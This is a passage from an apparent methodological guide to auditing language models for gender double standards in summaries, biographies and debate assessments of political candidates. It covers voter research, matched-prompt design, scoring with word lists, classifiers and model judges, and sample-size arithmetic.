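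Voters were about as willing to support women as men when coverage was positive, but much less willing to support women than men when it was negative, with a gap of −1.01 standard deviations and a Bayes factor of about 8. This pattern looks like a double standard, and it agrees with the campaign simulations, in which bad news hurt women more. The direction of the gap is much more certain than its size. The plausible range runs from −1.77 to −0.43, and a gap of a full standard deviation would be very large for this field.

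Coverage of communal traits produced the strongest evidence of harm to women. When a news item described candidates as caring or cooperative, voters rated women as less viable than men, meaning less able to win or to do the job. The gap was modest (−0.24), but the evidence for it was strong, with a Bayes factor of 167. There was no such difference in voting intentions, so the harm may be limited to how viable women seem.

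Compliments like "a compassionate voice for families", from the invented summary of Ellen Marsh, seem to help a woman less than a man. McDonald and Piatak likewise found that claiming to care helped David Allen but did little for Debbie. A model that praised women's warmth and men's strength equally could therefore lead readers to rate the women's chances lower.

### Family and appearance

It is unclear whether voters hold motherhood against women. In *The Ties That Double Bind* (2018), Teele, Kalla and Rosenbluth ran conjoint experiments with American voters and public officials and found no such double standard. Respondents evaluated women and men with identical profiles similarly and preferred candidates who were married with children, whatever the candidate's gender.

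Voters' preference for candidates who are parents creates what Teele and colleagues call a double bind for women. Women still do more of the work of raising a family, so it is harder for them to meet this preference while pursuing a political career. This puts women at a disadvantage, but it is not a double standard, because having a family helps female and male candidates by similar amounts.

The media experiments offer weak evidence of a penalty for mothers. When coverage mentioned children, Rohrbach and colleagues found that voters rated women as less viable than men (−0.44) but more competent on feminine issues (+0.25). Both Bayes factors were only about 2, and the plausible range for viability includes zero. The media and conjoint experiments may also measure different things, because a conjoint table lists the number of children for every candidate, while a journalist chooses to mention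 them, and readers may take that choice as a hint that the children matter.

The evidence on looks is somewhat stronger. Women lost support relative to men when coverage described their appearance positively (−0.37, Bayes factor 12.5) or mentioned it neutrally (−0.58, Bayes factor 2.5). The results for negative descriptions of appearance and for calling a candidate attractive were inconclusive. The penalty may arise because talk about looks draws attention away from a woman's qualifications.

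A meta-analysis by Van der Pas and Aaldering, cited by Rohrbach and colleagues, found that news coverage of women politicians focuses more on their appearance and family than coverage of men does. A language model trained on such coverage could pick up the same emphasis.

### Emotion, attacks and scandals

Brescoll (2016) cites a Gallup poll from 2000 in which over 90% of Americans said women are the more emotional sex. The exceptions are anger and pride, which people associate with men. A woman might therefore confirm a damaging stereotype by crying in public, or suffer backlash for losing her temper.

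Deborah Jordan Brooks tested these ideas in *He Runs, She Runs* (2013), using experiments on how Americans react to women and men in politics. She found few double standards, even for displays of emotion and toughness. The later meta-analysis supports her on emotion. When coverage described candidates' emotions, the data favoured no gender difference in votes by a factor of 6, and no difference in perceived agency by a factor of more than 10. Emotional women seemed slightly more communal than emotional men (+0.14), with very strong evidence for a difference, but this stereotype doesn't appear to reduce votes for women.

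Voters seem to judge men more harshly than women over scandals and attacks. Women kept more support than men when the coverage concerned a scandal (+0.23, Bayes factor 50) or the candidate's attacks on an opponent (+0.67, Bayes factor 2). Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that voters may notice the sexism in some of this coverage and overcompensate, or may feel protective towards a woman who is being criticised.

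Studies disagree about whether scandals hurt women more. McDonald and Piatak cite research in which scandals were especially harmful to women, because people expect women to be more honest and a scandal destroys that advantage. They also cite experiments by Cassese and Holman, in which attacks on a woman's supposedly feminine strengths were particularly damaging. In the meta-analysis, however, negative coverage in general hurt women more, but scandal coverage hurt them less. The effect probably depends on the kind of bad news, since doubts about competence, unlike corruption, fit a stereotype of women leaders.

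### Asymmetries to test in language models

The table ranks the asymmetries by how well the human evidence supports them, not by how large they are. Pooled results count for more than single experiments, and a result counts for less when other studies contradict it. Rohrbach and colleagues tested dozens of combinations, so a Bayes factor of 2 could easily be due to chance. The last two rows are comparisons where voters seem to treat women and men alike. They are worth including in prompts based on the table, because a gap there would appear in the model's descriptions but not in voters' judgments.

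| Attribute or behaviour | Asymmetry to look for | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Traits and issues in general | Women get communal traits and care issues, men get agentic traits and defence or the economy | Strong but slight: 63 studies pooled by Banducci and colleagues |
| Praise for warmth or caring | Makes a woman seem less viable than a man | Fairly strong: a precise pooled estimate, with some support from McDonald and Piatak, but no effect on votes |
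| Signs of incompetence, thin qualifications or bad press | Cost a woman more | Fairly strong: two campaign simulations, experiments by Bauer and a pooled estimate of uncertain size |
| Scandal | Costs a man more | Moderate: a clear pooled estimate, but some studies found the opposite |
| Mention of appearance | Costs a woman support, even when flattering | Moderate: pooled estimates that vary with the wording |
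| Ambition or claims to leadership | Cost a woman more, perhaps only with some wording or among Republicans | Mixed: two experiments found backlash, and five by Saha and Weeks found none overall |
| Children | Make a woman seem less viable | Weak: a small Bayes factor, and no double standard in the conjoint experiments by Teele and colleagues |
| Attacks on an opponent | Cost a man more | Weak: a small Bayes factor and a very wide range |
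| Tears, anger and other emotion | None expected in overall support | Evidence against an asymmetry, from Brooks and from Rohrbach and colleagues |
| Choice of policy issues to discuss | None expected | Evidence against an asymmetry, clearest for masculine issues |

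## Designing matched prompts for summaries, biographies and debate assessments

An audit for double standards needs at least four prompts, describing a woman and a man, each with and without the behaviour in question. The scores for the invented Marsh record have the same layout. To test whether open ambition counts against a woman more than a man, an auditor replaces Marsh's refusals to compromise with open ambition.

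Before the first run, the auditor should write down a hypothesis that specifies the wording, the output and the direction of the expected effect. For example, the hypothesis could be that adding the sentence "She has said openly that she wants to be governor" makes Ellen Marsh's summary less favourable by a larger amount than the matching sentence does for Alan's. "Models dislike ambitious women" is too vague to test. The exact wording matters because voters in one experiment penalised a woman for a "will to power", while voters in others didn't mind a woman's interest in higher office.

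### Names, pronouns and labels

A prompt can indicate gender with a first name, a pronoun or a label such as "a woman candidate". Names look the most natural, but they also signal many things besides gender. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 American first names on 26 characteristics and found that the ratings varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, found that names chosen to signal race also signal class.

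Names suggest age as well as gender, which is easy to overlook. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, asked 830 Americans to picture people with various names. On average they imagined Deloris as 67 and Cayden as 16, so comparing the two would test age as much as gender. Birth records are a poor guide to these impressions. For example, people imagine women with long-popular names, such as Anna and Catherine, as younger than they really are.

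Language models respond to these signals too. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Gender affected the choice most, followed by age, the name's popularity and race.

Unwanted signals distort estimates of a level gap more than estimates of a double standard. Suppose a model writes less warmly about older people, and the name Ellen sounds older than Alan. Ellen's summaries then score lower whether or not the prompt mentions her ambition, and the age penalty cancels out when the auditor subtracts one score from the other. The penalty doesn't cancel if age changes how the model treats ambition, which is plausible because a first run for governor looks different at 35 than at 70. Stating each candidate's age in the prompt should remove most of this problem.

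It also helps to use ten or more pairs of names, matched on the age, race and class that people associate with them. The auditor should then ask the model, in separate conversations, what it associates with each name, because these associations differ between models. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), four models agreed completely on which names were Black and which were white, but one model rated 93% of the Black names as lower status and another rated none of them as lower status.

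Pronouns carry fewer associations besides gender. "Senator Marsh" followed by "she" or "he" reads naturally, but a short text may contain only two or three pronouns, which may be a weak signal. An explicit label makes gender unmistakable, but it also draws attention to gender and rarely appears in real campaign material. Labels and names can also give different results. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, most models favoured or disfavoured groups less when the prompt used names instead of explicit labels.

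In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's gender with names, explicit labels or earlier conversations. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which gender did better. Relying on one cue would have given the minority answer 22.6% of the time. Names never gave the minority answer for gender, which is a reason to use them. But these cues described the person asking for advice, and a model may respond differently to the gender of a politician it is describing.

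A first name with matching pronouns is probably the best way to signal gender in the main version of the prompts, because voters' own material signals it that way. The auditor can then rerun part of the audit twice, once with pronouns alone and once with a gender label, and report each result separately.

Separate runs can also show which part of the cue matters. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) asked models how urgently emergency patients needed care, using case descriptions that differed only in the patient's name and gender. Both Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent than the man more often than the reverse. When the researchers changed the gender words but kept the name, the imbalance vanished in Gemini but persisted in DeepSeek. They also replaced names with others of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, a check that a candidate audit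 needs too. If replacing Ellen with another woman's name changes the summaries as much as replacing it with Alan, the audit has not found an effect of gender.

### Invented and real candidates

Researchers can change the gender of an invented candidate, such as "Ellen Marsh", and keep everything else the same, because nobody has written about her. When the prompt names a real female senator, the model draws on whatever it learned in training about her party, record and scandals, and there is no male senator with the same history to compare her with.

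In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) measured how much politicians' reputations affect models' ratings. They inserted the names of 1,319 real politicians into 450 sentences from the news and asked models how positive each sentence was about the person. The models rated the same sentences more positively with left-wing and centrist names than with right-wing ones. When the researchers replaced each politician's name with an invented one matched for gender, birth year and country, most of the political differences disappeared.

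A compromise is to keep real material and change the name on it. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models real speeches from the European Parliament and asked them to predict the speaker's vote. They ran the speeches with no gender labels, with the true labels, with every speaker labelled male, with every speaker labelled female, and with all labels reversed. A model may recognise a famous speech or record and ignore the label. An auditor can check for this by removing the name and asking the model whose speech or record it is.

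Real candidates are still worth testing afterwards, since they are the ones voters ask about. The auditor can match women and men on party, office and experience and see whether the answers differ. This can reveal a gap but can't show that gender caused it. Invented names also need checking, because a name like Alan Marsh may belong to a real state legislator.

### Party as a third factor

Even when a prompt omits party, a model may associate the candidate's gender with one. Women in American politics are more often Democrats, so the model may describe Ellen as it would a Democrat but not Alan. Part of the apparent gender gap would then be a party gap. Elbouanani and colleagues found a similar problem. With invented names, the models rated sentences about women slightly more positively than sentences about men. Women were also overrepresented on the left, so some of the remaining advantage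 for left-wing politicians probably came from gender.

Prompts should state the candidate's party and combine each party with every combination of the other attributes. Varying gender, ambition and party, with two values each, produces eight prompts. The auditor should report the results for each party separately, so that opposite effects don't cancel out.

The rest of the candidate's record has to be plausible for either party. A road-funding bill is, but an abortion bill would make one of the two versions of the candidate unusual for their party.

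### Conditions to fix before the first run

| Condition | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The same short text every time, saved with the results | Standing instructions can change the tone of an answer |
| Memory and earlier chats | None, with a new conversation for every prompt | The model might compare Ellen with Alan |
| Web search | Off, or limited to fixed results | Live results change from hour to hour |
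| Randomness | The product's default | Voters get the default |
| Repeats | The same number for every prompt | One answer may be a fluke |
| Run order | Shuffled | An update halfway through would otherwise affect one gender more |
| Model | Exact version and date | Providers replace models under the same name |

Using separate conversations is similar to a practice in résumé studies, where researchers usually show each version of a résumé to a different person, according to *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024). Memory can also affect a model's answers. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 midterms and found that one remembered sentence identifying the user as a Republican shifted the sources the models cited to the right.

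Prompts still need to be repeated when the model's randomness is set to zero. Young and Matthews submitted 500 cases twice at that setting, and 0.4% of the answers changed. Those answers were single numbers from 1 to 5, and a paragraph about a candidate can vary in far more ways.

The auditor must also decide whether to test the chatbot itself or the model behind it, which developers offer through a programming interface (API). The API gives more control, but its answers often differ from those of the chatbot, which comes with extra instructions and safeguards. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, used APIs because chatbots limited the number of questions and adapted to earlier chats. A reasonable plan is to run the full audit through the API and repeat a small part of it by hand in the chatbot.

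### A summary, with and without ambition

For the summary, the auditor supplies a dossier of a few hundred words and asks for a summary of about 80 words for a voter. An extract might read:

> Ellen Marsh, 52, is a Democratic state senator in her second term. She chairs the transport committee and wrote last year's road-funding bill. She has said openly that she wants to be governor and has begun raising money for the race.

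In the version without ambition, the last sentence becomes "She has said openly that she plans to hold hearings and has begun inviting witnesses for the spring." It has the same number of words and pronouns as the original. Deleting the ambitious sentence instead would shorten the dossier and reduce its gender cues. The dossier also omits Marsh's refusals to compromise, because a model might treat them as a sign of ambition.

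The man's version of each prompt differs from the woman's only in the name and pronouns. The candidate's age, party, office and achievements, the order of the facts and the instruction stay the same.

Real dossiers are harder to swap, and the best worked example comes from social care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used Meta's Llama 3 to swap the gender in descriptions of older people's needs, then had Llama 3 and three other models summarise both versions. Llama 3 first made a copy of each description with corrected spelling and punctuation, then produced the swapped version from that copy. Otherwise, only the swapped versions would have been free of typing errors. Rickman then discarded pairs whose versions differed in the number of sentences or the number of words in each sentence, ignoring words like "man" and "woman". Of 2,030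 descriptions of at least 200 words, 617 pairs remained after this check and earlier exclusions for length, duplication and content that couldn't be swapped.

A candidate's dossier can reveal gender through a women's caucus, a rival's quotation with "she" in it, or a web address that contains the original name. When an auditor changes a female candidate to a male one, her husband has to become a wife, or the two versions will differ in sexual orientation as well as gender. Some facts, such as being the first woman to chair the committee, have no counterpart, so the auditor has to delete them from both versions.

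A failed gender swap is often obvious, as when the text describes Alan Marsh as a former Miss Ohio. A single "her" left in the fourth paragraph is just as damaging and much easier to miss. Searching for gendered words catches most of these mistakes, but someone should still read every pair.

Removing such words doesn't remove every trace of gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after researchers removed identifying details. Journalists may likewise have chosen different adjectives for a woman senator, and these would remain after the swap. Starting with some dossiers about women and some about men, as Rickman did, keeps the leftover cues from always suggesting the same gender.

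### A biography, with children and a career gap

For the biography, the auditor supplies a sheet of about 20 facts on a first-time candidate, named either Laura or Mark Finch, and asks for 80 words for a voter guide. The sheet gives the year of birth, a degree in civil engineering, several jobs, volunteer work and positions on local issues. The facts won't all fit into 80 words, so the model has to leave some out, and its selection shows what it emphasises.

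Two of the facts vary. Finch lives in Dayton either with two children, aged 11 and 13, or near the river. The entry for 2013–2016 reads either "no employment listed" or "engineer, Harlan Bridges". Crossing both facts with gender makes eight sheets, or 16 if party also varies. An auditor who always paired the children with the employment gap would need half as many sheets, but couldn't tell which of the two caused a difference in the output.

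The sheet deliberately gives no reason for the gap. If the biography says that Laura "stepped back to raise her family", the model has invented the reason, and the phrase counts as a stereotyped description. If the biography mentions the children more often for Laura than for Mark, that is selective emphasis. A double standard would appear if the gap reduced Laura's apparent experience more than Mark's.

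The two candidates' profiles give the same dates, employers and qualifications in the same order. A maiden name, a women's college or membership of a fraternity can unintentionally reveal a candidate's gender.

Some swaps fail even though every sentence is grammatical and possible. Many readers would find three years of maternity leave long but three years of paternity leave extraordinary, so the two sheets wouldn't convey equally ordinary facts. Listing a career gap without a reason reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, since fathers leave work to look after children less often than mothers do.

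The nearest precedent is an audit of résumé screening by Veldanda and colleagues. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* reports that they edited résumés to reveal race, gender, political orientation or pregnancy, then asked Claude, Bard and GPT whether each résumé suited a type of job. Biographies take more work to score than the models' yes-or-no answers, but they can also show what a model emphasizes or omits.

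### A debate, with interruptions or anger

For the debate, the auditor writes one transcript with two speaking parts, A and B, and asks the model who did better and why. In one version, A interrupts B six times. In the other, the moderator cuts in at the same six points to keep time. B's answers therefore break off in the same places in both versions. These breaks may affect a model judge's assessment. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) suggests that clear structure and paragraphing may be one reason a model judge gave higher scores to speeches written by GPT-4.1.

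Swapping the speaker labels turns a woman who interrupts a man into a man who interrupts a woman. This changes the gender of both speakers at once, so a harsher verdict on the man could mean that the model dislikes interruptions by men or that it dislikes interruptions of women. Debates between two women and between two men separate these explanations:

| Part A, who interrupts in half the versions | Part B |
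|---|---|
| Woman | Man |
| Man | Woman |
| Woman | Woman |
| Man | Man |

A fifth set labels the candidates "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2", which gives a rough baseline for whether the model is too hard on one gender or too easy on the other. Labels can greatly change how models judge identical text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate 4,800 statements on social and political topics. The models' ratings largely agreed when no source was given, but the agreement broke down when the researchers named one.

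The auditor should also run each debate in both speaking orders, which brings the total to 16 transcripts, not counting the baseline. Swapping the labels already ensures that women speak first as often as men, but if A, the interrupter, always spoke first, the result might not hold for interrupters who speak second. Running both orders works only if the opening statements and answers make sense in either order, since a rebuttal can't come before the argument it rebuts. The order of the names in the question "Who did better, Marsh or Cole?" should alternate as well.

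The strength of order effects depends on the model. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first affected GPT-4o more than the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. An auditor can measure the effect by changing only the order. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) did this for debates about whether news items were fake, and separately tested the effect of the two sides' names.

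Testing how models describe anger requires a separate set of transcripts. In the angry version, Candidate A says, "That is false, and I am sick of hearing it," and in the calm one, "That is false, and I have answered it before tonight." A transcript conveys anger less vividly than a recording, but it lets researchers change the candidate's gender label without also changing a voice and face.

Debates reveal gender more readily than dossiers do, because speakers address each other by name, mention their families and say "sir" or "ma'am". A gender swap typically fails because another speaker's line was left unchanged, such as "let her finish" said about a candidate who is now a man. The prompt then contains conflicting cues about that candidate's gender.

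The arguments themselves can also suggest a gender. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) examined cases where GPT-4o was confident but wrong about European Parliament speeches, and found that it often guessed the speaker's gender from tone, style and topic. An auditor can remove the labels and ask the model to guess each speaker's gender. If it usually guesses that A is a man, the label "Ellen" conflicts with the text but "Alan" doesn't, so A's part needs rewriting.

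### Supplying fixed search results

All three designs can run with web search off, but many voters use chatbots that search the web. A live search would break the match between the prompts, because it might find a real Ellen Marsh but no Alan Marsh, or return different pages an hour later.

Hagar's method for the midterm questions solves this by giving the model an offline search tool. For a given question, the tool returned the same ten articles whatever the model searched for, each with a title, a web address and a 40-word excerpt. A second tool opened saved copies of the full pages. Hagar shuffled the articles between repeats but kept the same order across the conditions being compared. One condition added an irrelevant fact, that the user kept a houseplant on their desk, to check whether extra text alone changed the answers.

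To adapt this for a biography, an auditor would write ten short articles about Laura Finch, swap the gender in all of them, and ask "Who is Laura Finch?" or "Who is Mark Finch?" The swap has to cover headlines, addresses and captions.

Fixed search results exclude one possible source of unequal treatment, differences in press coverage. If the press writes more about women's families, a live search will return more articles about families when the candidate is a woman, and the chatbot will reproduce that imbalance. An audit with fixed results measures only what the model does with equal material. Hagar also warns that findings from such a setup may not apply to commercial products.

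### Languages that mark gender

In English, swapping the candidate's gender changes a name and a few pronouns. In French, an ambitious man is *ambitieux* and an ambitious woman *ambitieuse*, and many other adjectives, participles and job titles change as well. Gender cues appear throughout the text, so a natural version without them is difficult to write. A find-and-replace that misses an adjective leaves a man described with a feminine form. In Finnish and Turkish, which have no separate words for "he" and "she", the name may have to be the only cue.

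Elbouanani and colleagues worked in six languages. They wrote a male and a female version of every sentence by hand, and dropped sentences if changing the name would make them false or ungrammatical. Native speakers then checked the Russian, Chinese and Arabic machine translations for changes in meaning and gender errors. Rickman's word counts can't replace this check, because a wrong ending doesn't change the number of words in a sentence.

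Spanish speakers can call a woman president *la presidente* or *la presidenta*, and the choice can sound political, so an auditor could use both forms and report the results separately. Because gender cues are stronger in some languages than in others, a larger gap in French than in English wouldn't prove that the model is more biased in French.

### Repeating the audit

An audit describes a model only as it was on the dates of testing. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tracked which topics models refused to discuss and detected unannounced changes in company policy. Cen and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily before the 2024 election and found both gradual drift and sudden shifts, some without a known cause.

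Invented candidates are especially useful for comparing a model's answers over time. When answers about a real candidate change, the cause may be the model or the campaign. An invented candidate such as Ellen Marsh has no campaign news, so if the same dossier produces different summaries in March and September, the system has changed.

The auditor still has to rule out chance. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes sampling many answers to the same prompts at regular intervals and testing whether their overall distribution has changed. The auditor could reasonably repeat the audit at every new release, and more often before an election. Daily runs are expensive, since Cen and colleagues spent about $33,500 in four months, but a candidate audit needs far fewer prompts.

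Saving every answer is essential because old models become unavailable. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's answers from February with Grok 4.3's answers to the same questions in July, and found that the two releases differed in which users got an answer at all. By then Grok 3 could no longer be queried, so the comparison depended on the saved answers. Keeping some dossiers unpublished is also wise, in case the published ones end up in the next model's training data.

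## Scoring the texts and estimating the difference

An audit produces thousands of short texts, and the auditor has to turn each one into a number before comparing women with men. It is safest to count things that a text either contains or doesn't, because this takes little judgement.

### Counting facts

For each fact on the sheet, such as the children or the engineering degree, the auditor marks yes or no for whether the Finch biography mentions it. The auditor also records additions, such as an invented reason for the employment gap.

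How a text names the candidate is just as easy to count. Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, analysed 10 million comments. Users called male politicians by surname alone in 70% of mentions and female politicians in 22%. They used the first name alone in 2% of mentions for men and 25% for women. Some women politicians share a surname with a famous husband, which might explain part of this gap. An audit comparing Laura and Mark Finch rules out this explanation, because they have the same surname and no famous relatives.

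Counts also avoid the problem of shifting standards, because "wrote the road-funding bill" means the same for a woman and a man.

Counting facts misses differences in tone. "Can be difficult to work with" and "held out for a better deal" both report Marsh's refusals to compromise, so a count of facts would score them the same. An audit therefore also needs to measure wording, but adjectives of praise shouldn't be its main outcome.

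### Word lists and pointwise mutual information

The oldest way to measure wording is to use word lists to count agentic words such as "led" and communal words such as "caring", then compare the totals for women and men. Anyone can repeat the count, but lists miss most of the words people write. Marjanovic and colleagues found that three published lists together covered only 32.5% of the words they most needed to classify.

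Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, tested a word list on 373 sentences, each clearly agentic or communal. It labelled 46.7% correctly, which is worse than chance. Exactly 46.7% of the sentences were communal, so the method apparently gave every sentence the same label, presumably because so few contained a listed word. A sentiment classifier, which rates text as positive or negative, got 52.3% right. Sentiment can't distinguish praise for warmth from praise for leadership, because both are positive.

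Pointwise mutual information (PMI) needs no list. It finds the words that go with each gender:

PMI(w, g) = ln [ P(w, g) / (P(w) × P(g)) ]

P(w, g) is the probability that a description uses the word w and is about someone of gender g. P(w) and P(g) are the separate probabilities of the word and the gender. If the two are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. A positive value means the word appears with that gender more often than it would by chance. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) applied the formula to words that language models generated about politicians.

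In the Reddit data, "pantsuit" had a PMI of 1.41 for women. Undoing the logarithm gives 4.1, so women were 4.1 times as common among the politicians whom users described with this word as among all the politicians. Women made up 18.8% of all the politicians (3,742 of 19,877), so they made up about 77% (4.1 × 18.8%) of those described with "pantsuit".

Marjanovic and colleagues got this figure by counting each politician once per word. When they counted every use of a word instead, "Somalian" ranked among the words most associated with women, with a PMI of 1.94, because of a single congresswoman, Ilhan Omar. An auditor should likewise count dossiers rather than texts, so that one unusual dossier can't dominate the results.

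PMI is also misleading when the two groups differ in size. Men were 81% of the politicians, so no word could score above 0.21 for men, while the maximum for women was 1.67. "Bloke" had the highest male score, 0.17, although about 96% of the politicians described with it were men. Matched prompts remove this problem because they produce equal numbers of texts about women and men, which makes the maximum 0.69 for both.

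Rare words can still get high scores by luck. A sensible precaution is to use PMI on half of the dossiers to find suspicious words, then count those words in the other half.

### Classifiers of agentic and communal sentences

A classifier can recognise that "she turned the committee around" is agentic even if none of those words is on a word list. To train one, Wan and Chang had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies in an agentic and a communal version, and two people relabelled the results. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on most of the 3,724 sentences, and it labelled 91.7% of the test sentences correctly. Because every original sentence appears in both versions, the classifier had little chance to learn that sentences about women are communal.

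Studies turn the labels into scores in different ways. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) scores each text by the share of its sentences that are agentic, then subtracts the women's average from the men's. Wan and Chang subtract the communal share from the agentic share within each text before comparing men and women. Since every sentence gets one label or the other, their gap is twice as large for the same texts, so 5 points on the first measure equals 10 on the second.

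A classifier that is accurate on one set of sentences may be less accurate on another. An earlier classifier, from *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), scored about 90% on its own test data but 66% on Wan and Chang's. Candidate summaries are likely to be even harder to classify. The test sentences were written to be agentic or communal, but a sentence like "Marsh is in her second term" is neither, and a two-label classifier will still assign it one of those labels. Before relying on a classifier, an auditor should label a few hundred sentences from the audit by hand and check the classifier's accuracy separately on texts about women and texts about men.

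### Human coders and model judges

People can judge tone, irony and faint praise better than a word list can. Researchers usually write a codebook with definitions and examples, have at least two people code the same texts independently, and report how much they agree beyond chance. Cohen's kappa measures this as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two coders who agree on 80% of texts when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.6. Marjanovic and colleagues' two coders reached 0.62 when they sorted words into categories such as profession, family and clothing. Wan and Chang report 0.90 on a related measure, but they had already removed ambiguous sentences, and they counted ChatGPT's intended label as a third coder.

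Coders are also slow, and they may share voters' stereotypes. A model judge, a language model that scores another model's text, is faster but may share them too. *BiasScope* (2026) lists preferences for stereotypical answers, particular pronouns and particular names among the possible biases of model judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tests for one kind of bias by labelling an answer as written by a man or a woman and checking whether the verdict changes.

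The effect of a biased judge on the results depends on the form of the bias. A fixed penalty on every text about a woman distorts the level gap but cancels out of the estimated double standard, as does a penalty for an older-sounding name. If the judge scores the word "ambitious" lower in texts about women, however, its own double standard is added to the estimate and does not cancel out.

Blinding the judge to gender is the main protection. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) sent its judge pairs of answers labelled "text1" and "text2", which hides little if the answers themselves contain gendered words. A more thorough procedure has four steps:

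1. Replace the name with "the candidate", "she" and "he" with "they", and words such as "chairwoman" and "husband" with "chair" and "spouse".
2. Ask a different model to guess the candidate's gender from the masked text. If it does much better than chance, look for cues that the masking missed.
3. Take a sample of texts, write each one as "she" and as "he", and have the judge score both. Any difference is the judge's own bias, since the texts are otherwise identical.
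4. If the judge compares texts in pairs, show each pair in both orders and average the scores.

Step 2 won't always give a clean result. If a summary calls Marsh "a compassionate voice for families", a model may classify Marsh as a woman because of the stereotype itself, and removing the phrase would remove what the audit is meant to measure.

Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, ran several of these checks. They asked 13 models for persuasive messages to a man or a woman, then had GPT-4o compare each pair of messages in both orders on 19 features, including agentic and communal language, scoring each from −3 to 3. Neutralising the gendered words barely changed the results (a correlation of about 0.99 with the original scores), and a second judge model broadly agreed with GPT-4o (0.81 to 0.85). These results are good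 evidence that pronouns weren't driving GPT-4o's scores, but they don't rule out a bias that both judges share.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes this problem.

So the auditor also needs to compare the judge with people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether a model can stand in for a human coder. At least three people label each text. The test swaps one of their labels for the model's and measures how much agreement falls, then repeats this many times on random resamples of the texts. By default, the model passes if the increase in disagreement is clearly below 10%. About 100 texts are often enough. An earlier version, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), required the same people to label every text.

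Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed the test in only 35% of the combinations, or 47% with the best prompt for each. A model passes by agreeing with people, so the test can't detect a prejudice that the judge and the human coders share. The coders should therefore work from masked texts too.

### The level gap, the AMCE and the double standard

Once every text has a score, the estimates themselves are simple arithmetic. For the invented Marsh scores, with and without the refusals to compromise, the two main estimates are:

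- **Level gap** = Ellen's average − Alan's average = 58 − 61.5 = −3.5
- **Double standard** = Ellen's change − Alan's change = (54 − 62) − (63 − 60) = −11

The figures 58 and 61.5 are marginal means, which are average outcomes for all profiles with a given feature, whatever their other features. The marginal mean is 61 for records without the refusals and 58.5 for records with them.

The AMCE of a feature is the difference between two marginal means when the researcher has randomised all the features independently. The AMCE of being a woman is therefore −3.5, the same as the level gap, and the AMCE of refusing to compromise is 58.5 − 61 = −2.5. The second figure averages a loss for Ellen and a gain for Alan, so it describes neither candidate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) gives the formal definition, which averages over the mix of other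 features the researcher chose. So if three quarters of the Marsh records had included the refusals, the level gap would have been −6.25.

Most researchers get these numbers from a regression:

score = a + b × woman + c × refusals + d × (woman × refusals)

Each variable is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. In the example, a = 60, b = 2, c = 3 and d = −11. The double standard is d, and b is the gap only for records without the refusals. A common mistake is to read b as the level gap, which here would suggest that the model slightly favours women.

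For yes/no outcomes, whether an effect is larger for men or women can depend on the scale. Suppose that listing two children on the sheet raises the share of biographies that call the candidate "family-oriented" from 5% to 10% for men and from 50% to 60% for women. The effect is twice as large for women in percentage points, but it is larger for men in odds, which slightly more than double for men and rise by half for women. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran into this problem in a conjoint experiment. Job seekers valued a right to appeal 2.5 points more when a human was already involved in the decision, but this difference was no longer significant in a model based on odds. Percentage points are easier to interpret, and an auditor should commit to one scale before seeing the data.

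### How many answers an audit needs

Take a yes/no outcome near 50%, such as whether a summary mentions the road-funding bill. The auditor wants to detect a gap of 2 points between women and men. If the gap exists, the audit should have an 80% chance of finding it (its power). If there is no gap, the chance of a false alarm should be 5%. The number of independent answers for each gender is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0004 = 9,800

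The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The variance of a yes/no outcome at 50% is 0.5 × 0.5, and the formula doubles it because there are two groups. The audit needs 19,600 answers in all.

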